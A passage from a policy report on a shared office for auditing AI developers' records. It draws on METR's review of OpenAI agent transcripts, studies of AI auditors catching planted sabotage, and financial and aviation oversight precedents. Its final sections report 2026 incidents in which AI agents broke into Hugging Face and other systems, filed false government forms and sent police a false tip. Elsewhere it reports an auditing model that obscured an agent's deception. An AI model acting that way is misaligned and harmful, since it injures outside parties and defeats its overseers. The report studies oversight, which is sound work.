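The same investigation is the best available evidence on how much an outside team can check. The three investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between late July and mid-August 2026. They worked with a record of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

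Most transcripts were very long, and many ran to several million tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. Three people could not have read even a handful of these transcripts in full in six days, so they used AI agents, mostly running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

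The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to absorb much of it. They ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, but read little of the analysis for several of them. They say the agents were often unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones reported that Greenblatt later described their output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

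The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. In one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators found no sign that it was lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A shared office should therefore use models from more than one developer and not rely on a company's own model to judge that company's records.

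Even so, the investigators think a similar study would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI. Better records would also have helped, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, and the team had to estimate the time of each action from clues such as an agent checking the clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. A ledger with a time in every entry would have made these estimates unnecessary.

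Other outside teams have had very different amounts of time. METR's later study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving used about 11 weeks of internal data, along with interviews, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days to assess OpenAI's Astra. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that a voluntary standard for such evaluations says at least 20 are often necessary. These cases show that companies currently decide how much time outsiders get, so an office would need the power to set its own schedule. The teams were doing different jobs, so the figures don't show how long a ledger inspection should take.

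### How well AI reviewers perform

Researchers can measure an AI reviewer by planting faults and counting how many it finds. In 2025 Anthropic tested three auditing agents in this way:

- An investigator looked for a hidden goal in a model that researchers had trained to keep it secret. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many copies worked in parallel and the system combined their findings.
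- A second agent wrote tests for particular behaviours. In 88% of runs, its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours.
- A third held many conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to read the many transcripts that it picked out.

Anthropic notes that planted faults may differ from real ones, and that it had used the hidden-goal test while developing the investigator, which may have inflated the score. The agents examined models, whereas an office would mostly examine records.

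A newer experiment is closer to the work an office would do. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers the complete records of 22 attempts to answer 10 research questions. A researcher had planted flaws in 12 of the attempts. In 104 audits of up to 90 minutes each, people with AI assistance fully identified the planted flaws only 17% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 did so 32% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 26%, although only the human auditors could run their own experiments. The sample was small, so the models' lead could be due to chance.

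False alarms were also a serious problem. If 1% of attempts were flawed, only about 1.6% of the human auditors' warnings would be correct. Combining reviews helped because reviewers noticed different things. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that none of the human auditors had even partly recognised. But someone would still have to work out which of the conflicting reports was right.

An AI reviewer's results can also depend on what it is told about the case, as the full title of *Audit tools of the trade* indicates. The office should therefore give its AI reviewers the same instructions and the same kinds of evidence for every developer. Otherwise, a difference between two companies' error rates might only reflect differences in how the office set up the reviews.

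Judging whether a log matches an entry should be much easier than finding a subtle flaw in a research project, so an office could hope to do better than 17%. But it would have to measure its own recognition rate and publish it with every clean result. If the office recognized every bad entry it checked, finding none in 299 would make it unlikely that more than 1% of the ledger is bad. If it recognized only 17% of them, the same result would be consistent with almost 6% of the ledger being bad, and the office would need 1,761 clean entries to lower that limit to 1%.

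## What financial auditing shows

Financial auditors routinely check samples of a company's records against other evidence, and American legislators have spent almost a century deciding who should check the auditors. The results are the closest available evidence of how a shared office for checking AI developers' records might work.

### The chain of checks on a company's accounts

Five checks stand behind the accounts of a company that sells shares to the US public:

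1. **Common rules.** The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private nonprofit, writes the rules that every company uses to calculate figures such as revenue and profit.
2. **The company's own controls.** One employee may have to approve a payment and another to send it, for example. The chief executive and finance chief also certify the accounts.
3. **A private auditor.** The company pays an accounting firm to test the records and give an opinion on the accounts.
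4. **The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).** It inspects the accounting firm's work and can fine the firm or bar it from auditing public companies.
5. **The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).** The government's markets regulator appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget and rules. It can also take companies and auditors to court itself.

Suppose a company records a $10 million sale that never took place. The auditor may include that sale in a sample and ask the customer to confirm it. If the auditor doesn't ask, a PCAOB inspector may later notice that the auditor's file contains no confirmation. But the inspector often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong, because they have no direct access to the company's managers or books.

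A shared AI office would replace the private auditor, because its examiners would go through the developer's own records. Another body would then have to inspect the office, as the PCAOB inspects auditors. If developers keep hiring their own auditors, as the White House accord envisages, the shared office could instead inspect those auditors. That would be closer to the plan of Brundage and colleagues, but the office would see the ledgers only secondhand.

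### How scandals built the chain

In financial auditing, the common rules came first. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) describes how American accountants responded to the 1929 stock market crash by writing down practices that businesses had developed over centuries. The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 then required companies to register with the government and report their finances regularly in a standard form. Congress left the details to the accountants, who refined them through several organisations until the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) took over in 1973.

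Accountants also largely policed themselves, and the biggest firms reviewed each other's work. That system lost its credibility when Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from the company the year before, more than half of it for work other than auditing. A strict audit would have put all of that income at risk. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but Andersen's clients had left long before then.

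A second huge fraud, at the telephone company WorldCom, led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor and required managers to report on whether their internal controls work. It also created new crimes for destroying records. An append-only ledger with outside copies of its roots would at least expose such destruction.

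### What a deficiency rate measures

The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, and most of its money comes from the companies whose accounts need auditing. The SEC (2026) approved a support fee of $306.0 million towards its 2026 budget of $362.1 million. Public companies pay $280.3 million of the fee, and brokers and dealers pay the rest. An accounting firm therefore can't threaten to take its business elsewhere when an inspector finds fault. But the SEC has to approve the fee and the budget every year, which gives whoever controls the SEC a lot of power over the inspectors.

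The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits at least 100 public companies, and otherwise at least once every three years. Inspectors look at parts of selected audits. Their main finding, called a Part I.A deficiency, means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts themselves may still be right. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest rates for the six firms that get yearly inspections:

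| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| *Those four combined* | *26%* | *20%* | *8%* |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

*Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, by year of inspection.*

Smaller audit firms tend to do worse in inspections. According to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025), inspectors found problems in about half of the audits they examined at eight mid-sized firms in 2024, compared with 39% of all the audits they examined that year.

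The PCAOB deliberately looks for audits likely to have problems, so the 39% deficiency rate cannot be applied to American audits as a whole. Its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 of the firm's audits. The PCAOB chose 48 because they looked risky, 12 at random and four to study particular topics, such as work the firm had sent to offshore centres. All three deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk. Over the three years to 2025, 21 of the 138 Deloitte audits chosen for risk were deficient (15%), compared with three of the other 45 (7%). The gap is in the expected direction, though the second group is small.

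The random part of the sample could in principle support an estimate for the whole firm, but 12 audits are too few. By the discovery formula, even if inspectors found no deficiencies in all 12, up to about 22% of the firm's audits could still be deficient. An AI office would need a larger random sample and should publish the results from that sample separately.

Even a trend in inspection results can mislead. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, examines whether the four largest firms improved or their inspector became more lenient. It puts the odds of chance alone producing the drop in their combined deficiency rate, from 20% to 8%, at 1 in 14,000. EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to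 remove findings. Firms have 30 days to contest a draft report with the board and another 30 to request an SEC review. The four reports for 2025 are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four for the year before had the same date.

This evidence is thin, as the author admits, and inspectors may also have chosen different audits or examined them differently. The law keeps the drafts and appeals secret, so outsiders can't settle the question. A shared AI office could avoid some of this suspicion by publishing how many findings its examiners proposed and how many it dropped after the developer objected.

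### The KPMG case

The inspections have failed in a more instructive way. In 2014 the PCAOB reported deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected (46%), up from 34% a year earlier. KPMG's leaders made improving its inspection results a priority. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order whose facts KPMG admitted, describes what followed.

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. He brought the confidential list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year and the criteria for choosing them. His new colleagues began asking about the list on his first day. Sweet later testified that when he held back, a senior partner told him to remember where his paycheck came from. KPMG also gave the selection criteria to a consultant who was building a model to predict future inspections.

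The 2015 inspection list had limited effect because KPMG had already locked the working papers for all but two of the audits on it, though partners could still use it to prepare answers for the inspectors. In 2016 KPMG staff got the next list early enough to reopen working papers. They reviewed and revised some of these papers after the firm had issued its audit reports, and the inspection results improved substantially. Staff obtained the list again in 2017, but others at the firm reported them before anyone changed the papers.

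KPMG paid $50 million for illicitly using data from its regulator, the PCAOB, and had to hire an outside consultant to review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The settlement also covered cheating on internal training exams. Some auditors had changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, and passed with fewer than 25% of their answers correct.

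Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024) reports that courts threw out the convictions of all six defendants in the criminal case, the last of them in March 2024. The fraud charges required prosecutors to show that someone had taken property. After rulings in other cases, prosecutors conceded that a regulator's inspection plans don't count as property.

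The case supports making developers deposit their root hash before the office draws its random sample, because until then there is no list of selected entries to steal. The difference between 2015 and 2016 suggests that locking records early matters at least as much as keeping the list secret, since the stolen list was most useful while the audit papers could still be changed. A ledger with hourly deposits would stay open to changes for an hour at most, provided each entry also contained the hash of its evidence.

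Secrecy would still matter for the part of the sample that the office chooses by risk. A developer that knew the criteria could label its entries to avoid them, or rehearse its staff. The office would need to limit how many employees know the criteria, and bar examiners from going straight to work for a developer they have inspected. This bar would be expensive, because developers can pay examiners far more. A ledger law should also make it a crime to leak or use the office's inspection plans, so that prosecutors need not prove the plans were property.

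### An inspector under political pressure

The PCAOB came close to abolition in 2025. A budget bill in Congress would have ended its funding and handed its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian struck out the provision, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Survives And Continues To Share Guidance With Audit Committees*. The SEC has since cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% and its chairman's pay by 52%. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) named a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at EY, one of the firms the PCAOB inspects. It also appointed three other members, leaving only one from the previous board.

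The new board wants lighter rules. In June it proposed dropping parts of a 2024 quality control standard, including a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their systems (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It also plans to overhaul its inspections to spot audit failures faster (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The SEC has yet to approve the board's 2027 budget.

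Enforcement may be moving to the SEC, which set up a unit for accounting and auditing misconduct in August 2026. Delays in PCAOB cases may be one reason. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports that the PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until it settles or decides them, and that the SEC's chief accountant has complained that firms "slow roll" those cases to put off disclosure. If an AI office also had to keep its cases confidential, developers would have the same reason to stall.

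This shows that an inspector with a secure legal basis and independent funding can still depend on the politicians who appoint its board, though it doesn't prove that inspections have become worse. A single AI office would be at least as exposed to political influence, since no other auditor would be looking at the same records.

### XBRL: a shared format for accounts

Investors can compare companies' accounts by computer because each company files them in the same format, eXtensible Business Reporting Language (XBRL). The company gives every number a tag from a public dictionary that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) maintains. A tag for revenue, for instance, comes with the company's identity, the period, the currency and the precision of the figure. Software can then collect the revenue figures of thousands of companies without anyone reading their reports.

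Charles Hoffman, an American accountant, began work on the idea in 1998. The SEC accepted voluntary filings from 2005, required them from about 500 of the largest companies in 2009, and extended the rule to the rest by 2011. The whole process took 13 years, even though accounting rules already defined what most of the tags meant.

US bank regulators got quicker results when they adopted XBRL for banks' quarterly reports in 2005. They gave banks the validation rules along with the format, so a bank's own software could catch a total that didn't add up before the bank sent its report. By the regulators' count, the share of reports that arrived without errors needing follow-up rose from 66% to 95%. A ledger standard could copy this by publishing the tests the office's software will run.

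XBRL's weak point is that a company may create a custom tag when none in the dictionary fits, and figures under that tag can't be matched with other companies' figures. Some custom tags describe something unusual, while others duplicate existing tags. AI developers would have a stronger case for creating tags because their work changes faster, but they would also have more to gain if an unfamiliar label kept an incident out of a comparison. The ledger could let them add detail in their own words while still requiring them to pick an event type from the common list.

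The SEC doesn't require auditors to check the tags in a company's financial filings. A company can have audited accounts but a wrongly tagged file, so a common format needs its own checks.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail: a shared record of trades

The Consolidated Audit Trail resembles an AI ledger more closely, because it records individual events. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Staff at the SEC and the futures regulator took nearly five months to publish an explanation of this "flash crash", partly because each exchange and group of brokers kept records in its own format. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, to build the audit trail as a single database of every order in US shares and options.

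A central system links reports from different trading firms. When an investor places an order, the broker records it. If the broker sends the order to an exchange, both record the transfer, and the exchange then records any trade. The firms submit their reports by the next morning, and the system joins them into one history. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time so that events appear in the right order. If one firm reports a transfer and the other doesn't, the gap is visible. An AI ledger could use the same test wherever an agent acts on another company's server, but most of what happens inside a developer has no second party to report it.

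The project ran years late. The SEC approved the exchanges' plan only in November 2016. The exchanges' first contractor missed its deadline, and they replaced it with a FINRA subsidiary in 2019. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash, and the part of the system that identifies customers was not complete until 2024. Under the 2016 plan, the system was to cost no more than $55 million a year to run. By 2025 the annual budget was close to $250 million, as the system took in hundreds of billions of records on a typical day.

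The fiercest dispute was about privacy. Under the original design, the database would have held investors' social security numbers and dates of birth, and critics warned that hackers or the government could use it to see what any American owned. In 2020 the SEC agreed to replace the social security numbers with codes. In February 2025 it also stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of most individual investors. The database could probably have held codes from the start, with brokers keeping the names until a regulator needed one. The designs for AI ledgers that keep only hashes in the central record follow the same principle.

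The exchanges and brokers also fought over who would pay for the database. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the database's cost for each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange, but let exchanges pass their share on to brokers. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in July 2025 because the SEC had not justified letting brokers bear the entire cost and had relied on an outdated economic analysis from 2016. The ruling left the database running. By then the SEC had spent 13 years on the system, and its owners still had no lawful formula for sharing the cost. A ledger law should set one before anyone starts building.

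### How FINRA works

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Two older self-regulatory bodies merged to form it in 2007. Almost any firm that trades shares for the public must join. FINRA examines its members, licenses their staff, and can fine them or expel them from the business.

FINRA's members fund it through charges based on their income, staff numbers and trading, plus fees for services such as registration. It therefore depends for money on the industry it polices rather than on Congress. To limit the industry's influence, FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, and the SEC supervises it closely. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions, though it doesn't approve FINRA's budget as it does the PCAOB's.

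In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA, a private body, probably couldn't expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business at once. The ruling matters for proposals for a "FINRA for AI" because a private office that could halt a developer's training runs might need a government agency to confirm each order first.

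### Rating agencies: when the checked choose the checker

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies, such as Moody's, to grade how safe they were. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank could take a bundle to a more compliant agency if the first agency's analyst thought it didn't deserve the top grade, AAA. An agency that refused to give the grade lost business immediately, while the penalty for a bad rating was years away and never large enough to threaten the agency's survival. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

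The agencies had government recognition, but that alone did not keep them honest. Scholl cites their example to argue against plans that would let AI developers choose among government-licensed private auditors. He expects those auditors to compete on speed and cost. Field experiments on who pays auditors give his view some support.

Public companies also pay their auditors, yet auditing has not failed on the same scale as credit rating. One likely reason is that a company that changes its auditor must publicly disclose the change and any recent disagreements over its accounts, whereas a bank could seek a second firm's rating on a bundle of loans without disclosing it. Auditors also face PCAOB inspections, and until 2006 no agency had comparable power over the rating firms. If developers hire their own auditors, the same disclosure rule would be easy to add. A single shared office would remove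 the choice of auditor, and a developer that disliked its findings would have to lobby the government instead.

### Where the comparison fails

Accountants measure almost everything in money, so they can add up thousands of sales, compare the total with the bank balance and say how large an error is. They also record every transaction twice, as something received and something given, so a missing entry often leaves the books out of balance. Most entries have a right answer, but some figures, such as the future losses on a loan, depend on judgement, and inspectors often find fault with how auditors test those estimates.

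AI safety has no common unit like money. Nobody can add a failed safety test to an unauthorised login, or say what share of a developer's risk one false entry represents. An auditor can reasonably ignore a $500 error in a company that earns $1 billion, but a single false entry about a break-in may matter more than the rest of the ledger. Chip-hours are the nearest equivalent to money because examiners can add them up, but they don't measure how dangerous a training run was.

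The timetable is also too slow for AI. The PCAOB's 2025 inspections mostly covered accounts for financial years that ended in 2024, and the public saw the results for the largest firms in August 2026. By then, a developer may have replaced a model several times.

A bad financial audit mainly hurts investors and lenders, who can read the published accounts and sell their shares if they don't trust them. O'Reilly expects this kind of public scrutiny to achieve far more than a central AI auditing agency could. But a ledger would stay mostly confidential, so outsiders could do little of the checking. An AI accident could also harm people who have no dealings with the developer. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American auditing regimes and finds that public bodies do more of the work themselves where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are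 uncertain, and the information is sensitive and costly to verify. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI, which is a reason to give the government a larger role than it has in financial auditing.

The largest difference is in the rules. Accountants in the 1930s standardised practices that businesses already used, whereas AI developers have had only a few years to form any. The research project that O'Reilly helps to lead began looking in 2024 for an AI equivalent of accounting principles. A year later it reported that it "didn't get very far initially", because the technology was too new for a standard language. It turned instead to the logs and monitoring data that technology companies already collect to run their systems.

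## What aviation recording and incident reporting show

Aviation is a closer precedent for the logs of AI agents than accounting is, because US airliners have had to record their operation automatically since 1958. Aviation uses four systems to record failures and learn from them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the safety rules, has only limited power to use the information they collect to punish people.

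| System | What it collects | Who is in charge | Limits on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders | Prescribed measurements and cockpit sound | Airlines, then investigators after an accident | The FAA can't use the sound recording to fine or suspend a pilot |
| Accident investigation | All the evidence about one accident | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | The NTSB can't punish anyone, and courts can't use its conclusions in suits for damages |
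| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Confidential reports of errors and near misses | NASA, the space agency | The FAA can't use the reports, except those about accidents and crimes |
| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) | Data from routine flights, pooled among airlines | The FAA and the industry jointly | The FAA can't use airlines' flight data against them or their staff, except over crimes and deliberate acts |

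### Flight recorders

An airliner carries one recorder for measurements and another for cockpit sound. US rules list 88 measurements for most airliners built since August 2002, including altitude, engine thrust and the positions of the pilots' controls. The rules also set how accurate each measurement must be and how often the recorder must take it, such as once a second for altitude and eight times a second for vertical acceleration. The measurement recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of data in a case that can survive a crash and a fire.

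Airlines buy flight recorders built to an approved standard, so investigators get the same core data whichever airline was flying, and pilots have no say in what the recorder stores. A common ledger format would do the same for AI agents, but an AI developer would probably write its own recording software.

A recorder helps investigators only if it keeps the data long enough. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off. Congress has since required airliners to carry recorders that hold 25 hours.

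A factory record was missing too. Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair, but nobody had made the entry that should have triggered an inspection, and somebody had refitted the panel without its four bolts. The aircraft's recorders could not have revealed the missing entry, just as a complete log of an agent's actions can't show that a manager never approved them.

### Investigations that don't assign blame

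Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating accidents. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built can send representatives, as can the airline's home country. The investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator, and their only purpose is to prevent further accidents. Any proceedings over blame or liability must be separate. Investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish the final one within a year if they can.

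In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It lets the manufacturer and the airline supply experts, since they know the aircraft best, but it writes the conclusions alone. It can only recommend changes, so the Federal Aviation Administration may decline to make them.

No equivalent body exists for AI. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach went ahead because OpenAI agreed to it, and OpenAI could have refused.

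### How a confidential report travels through ASRS

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was created after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974. The crew had misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport and descended too early, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but *CALLBACK*, NASA's ASRS newsletter, explains that there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

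ASRS has filled that gap since April 1976. A report goes through four steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or dispatcher describes an error or hazard on a form. A separate strip holds the person's name and contact details.
2. At least two analysts read the report. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip with a date stamp, as proof of the report, and keeps no copy.
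4. Analysts remove or blur other clues, such as the exact date and the airline's name, and can then add the account to a public database.

The date stamp matters because a report can protect its author from a penalty. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension. To qualify, the pilot must have broken the rule inadvertently, reported it within 10 days and had no other violation on record in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or a pilot's lack of competence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

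The FAA pays for the programme, but NASA runs it. The FAA recognised that people would hesitate to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. NASA knew about flying but had no power to punish pilots. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a similar programme for charter companies, believes crews describe their own errors more fully when reports don't lead to enforcement. That is plausible, but the foundation has an interest in saying so.

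People evidently use ASRS. It received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to an August article by the aviation news service AIN (2025). At that rate, it would receive about 132,000 a year.

### Why the reports can't measure how often something happens

The number of reports depends on how many errors people make and what share of them they choose to report. Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in one year and report 10% of them, so NASA receives 100 reports. If they make 500 the next year but report 30%, NASA receives 150 reports, an increase of half even though the number of errors was halved.

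The protection also distorts the numbers. A pilot has more reason to report an error that a controller saw on radar than one nobody noticed. Several people may also report the same event, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* cautions that NASA doesn't verify what they write. When reports to ACSF's programme fell in 2025, the foundation acknowledged that the drop might simply reflect lower employee participation, according to AIN.

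The reports are still good evidence of what can go wrong and why. But counts of near misses would be just as unreliable for comparing AI developers, so a shared office should estimate error rates from its random samples of the ledgers.

### Pooling data from routine flights

ASIAS, which began in 2007, uses recorder data from flights on which nothing went wrong. MITRE, a nonprofit research company, combines these data with reports from airline staff and air traffic data. An airline can compare its flights with the average for all members, but it can't see a named competitor's results. A board of FAA and industry representatives approves the studies.

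Airlines share flight data because the law restricts its use. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using it to punish airlines or their employees, except for crimes and deliberate acts. Other rules prevent the public release of data that airlines supply voluntarily.

Pooling data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft there had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA had access to data that showed the pattern, but it hadn't closed the helicopter route.

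AI companies have taken some steps towards a similar pool. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. How the companies use it is unclear. In August 2026 an industry group proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026).

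Developers may want to read such reports without contributing any. To discourage this, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing information about risks, including near misses, only with developers that supply their own. Details of how a developer trains its models would go only to the government. Both rules would suit a pool of ledger data, because companies would have a reason to join and could do so without exposing their main commercial secrets.

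### When the manufacturer checks itself

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make checks on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays them and decides on their promotions.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was too high. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail surface each time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to know were not told of the change, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a faulty sensor made the software push a Lion Air plane's nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

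The Lion Air crash also followed a near miss. The day before, another crew had the same trouble in the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the motor that moves the tail surface. Their entry in the maintenance log mentioned some instrument warnings but not that they had cut the power, so the mechanics and the next crew had a true but incomplete record. A ledger could fail in the same way if an entry recorded an alert but not what staff had to do to stop the agent.

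A congressional inquiry concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the agency had not told it about problems they knew of. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure. Congress then required the FAA to approve each such employee and banned companies from interfering with their work. It kept delegation because the FAA still lacked the staff to do everything itself.

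Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed an agency for AI modelled on the FAA. Such an agency would face an even worse shortage of experts than the FAA does, so it might want to rely on the internal checking teams that the White House accord requires. The 737 MAX case suggests that an office should treat those teams' findings as evidence from the company and check a sample of them itself.

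### How the agent incidents of 2026 became known

Between July and October 2026, four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or tests. That count comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company executive who puts the true number at over 80. About half the incidents reached an outside party.

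The best-known incident began in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so the first public account came from the victim. OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

In other cases, the developer knew first but was slow to tell the victims. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models filled in live government forms and sent a false tip to the police.

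According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the UK government's AI Security Institute also found that agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so this isn't a failure rate for ordinary products.

| Incident | How it became known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face detected and disclosed it | Arnold and Llerena |
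| In UK government tests in July, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project | The AI Security Institute reported it on 4 August | Eurasia Review |
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI told the government 84 days after the breach | TechRadar |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test | Google confirmed it when the *Wall Street Journal* asked, about four months after a breach in May | Fischer and Presta; TechRadar |
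| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August | Anthropic told the State Department and disclosed it in October | Hoefer |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July | Anthropic found it 72 days later and told the police in early October | TechRadar; Hoefer |

The Philadelphia case shows a weakness in reporting deadlines. If a deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, poor monitoring gives the developer more time. A ledger entry recording when the action occurred would at least show how long discovery took.

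### Why the reporting rules missed these incidents

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, examined the reporting rules and found that the public had learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents breached and government testers. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

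The wording of California's law suggests why. Most of its definition of a "critical safety incident" requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The breach caused none of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent can therefore break into another company without the developer having to report it.

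From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but with essentially the same definition of a reportable incident, according to Fischer and Presta. The shorter deadline won't help with incidents that fall outside that definition, and Fischer and Presta write that no agent breakout so far has clearly met it.

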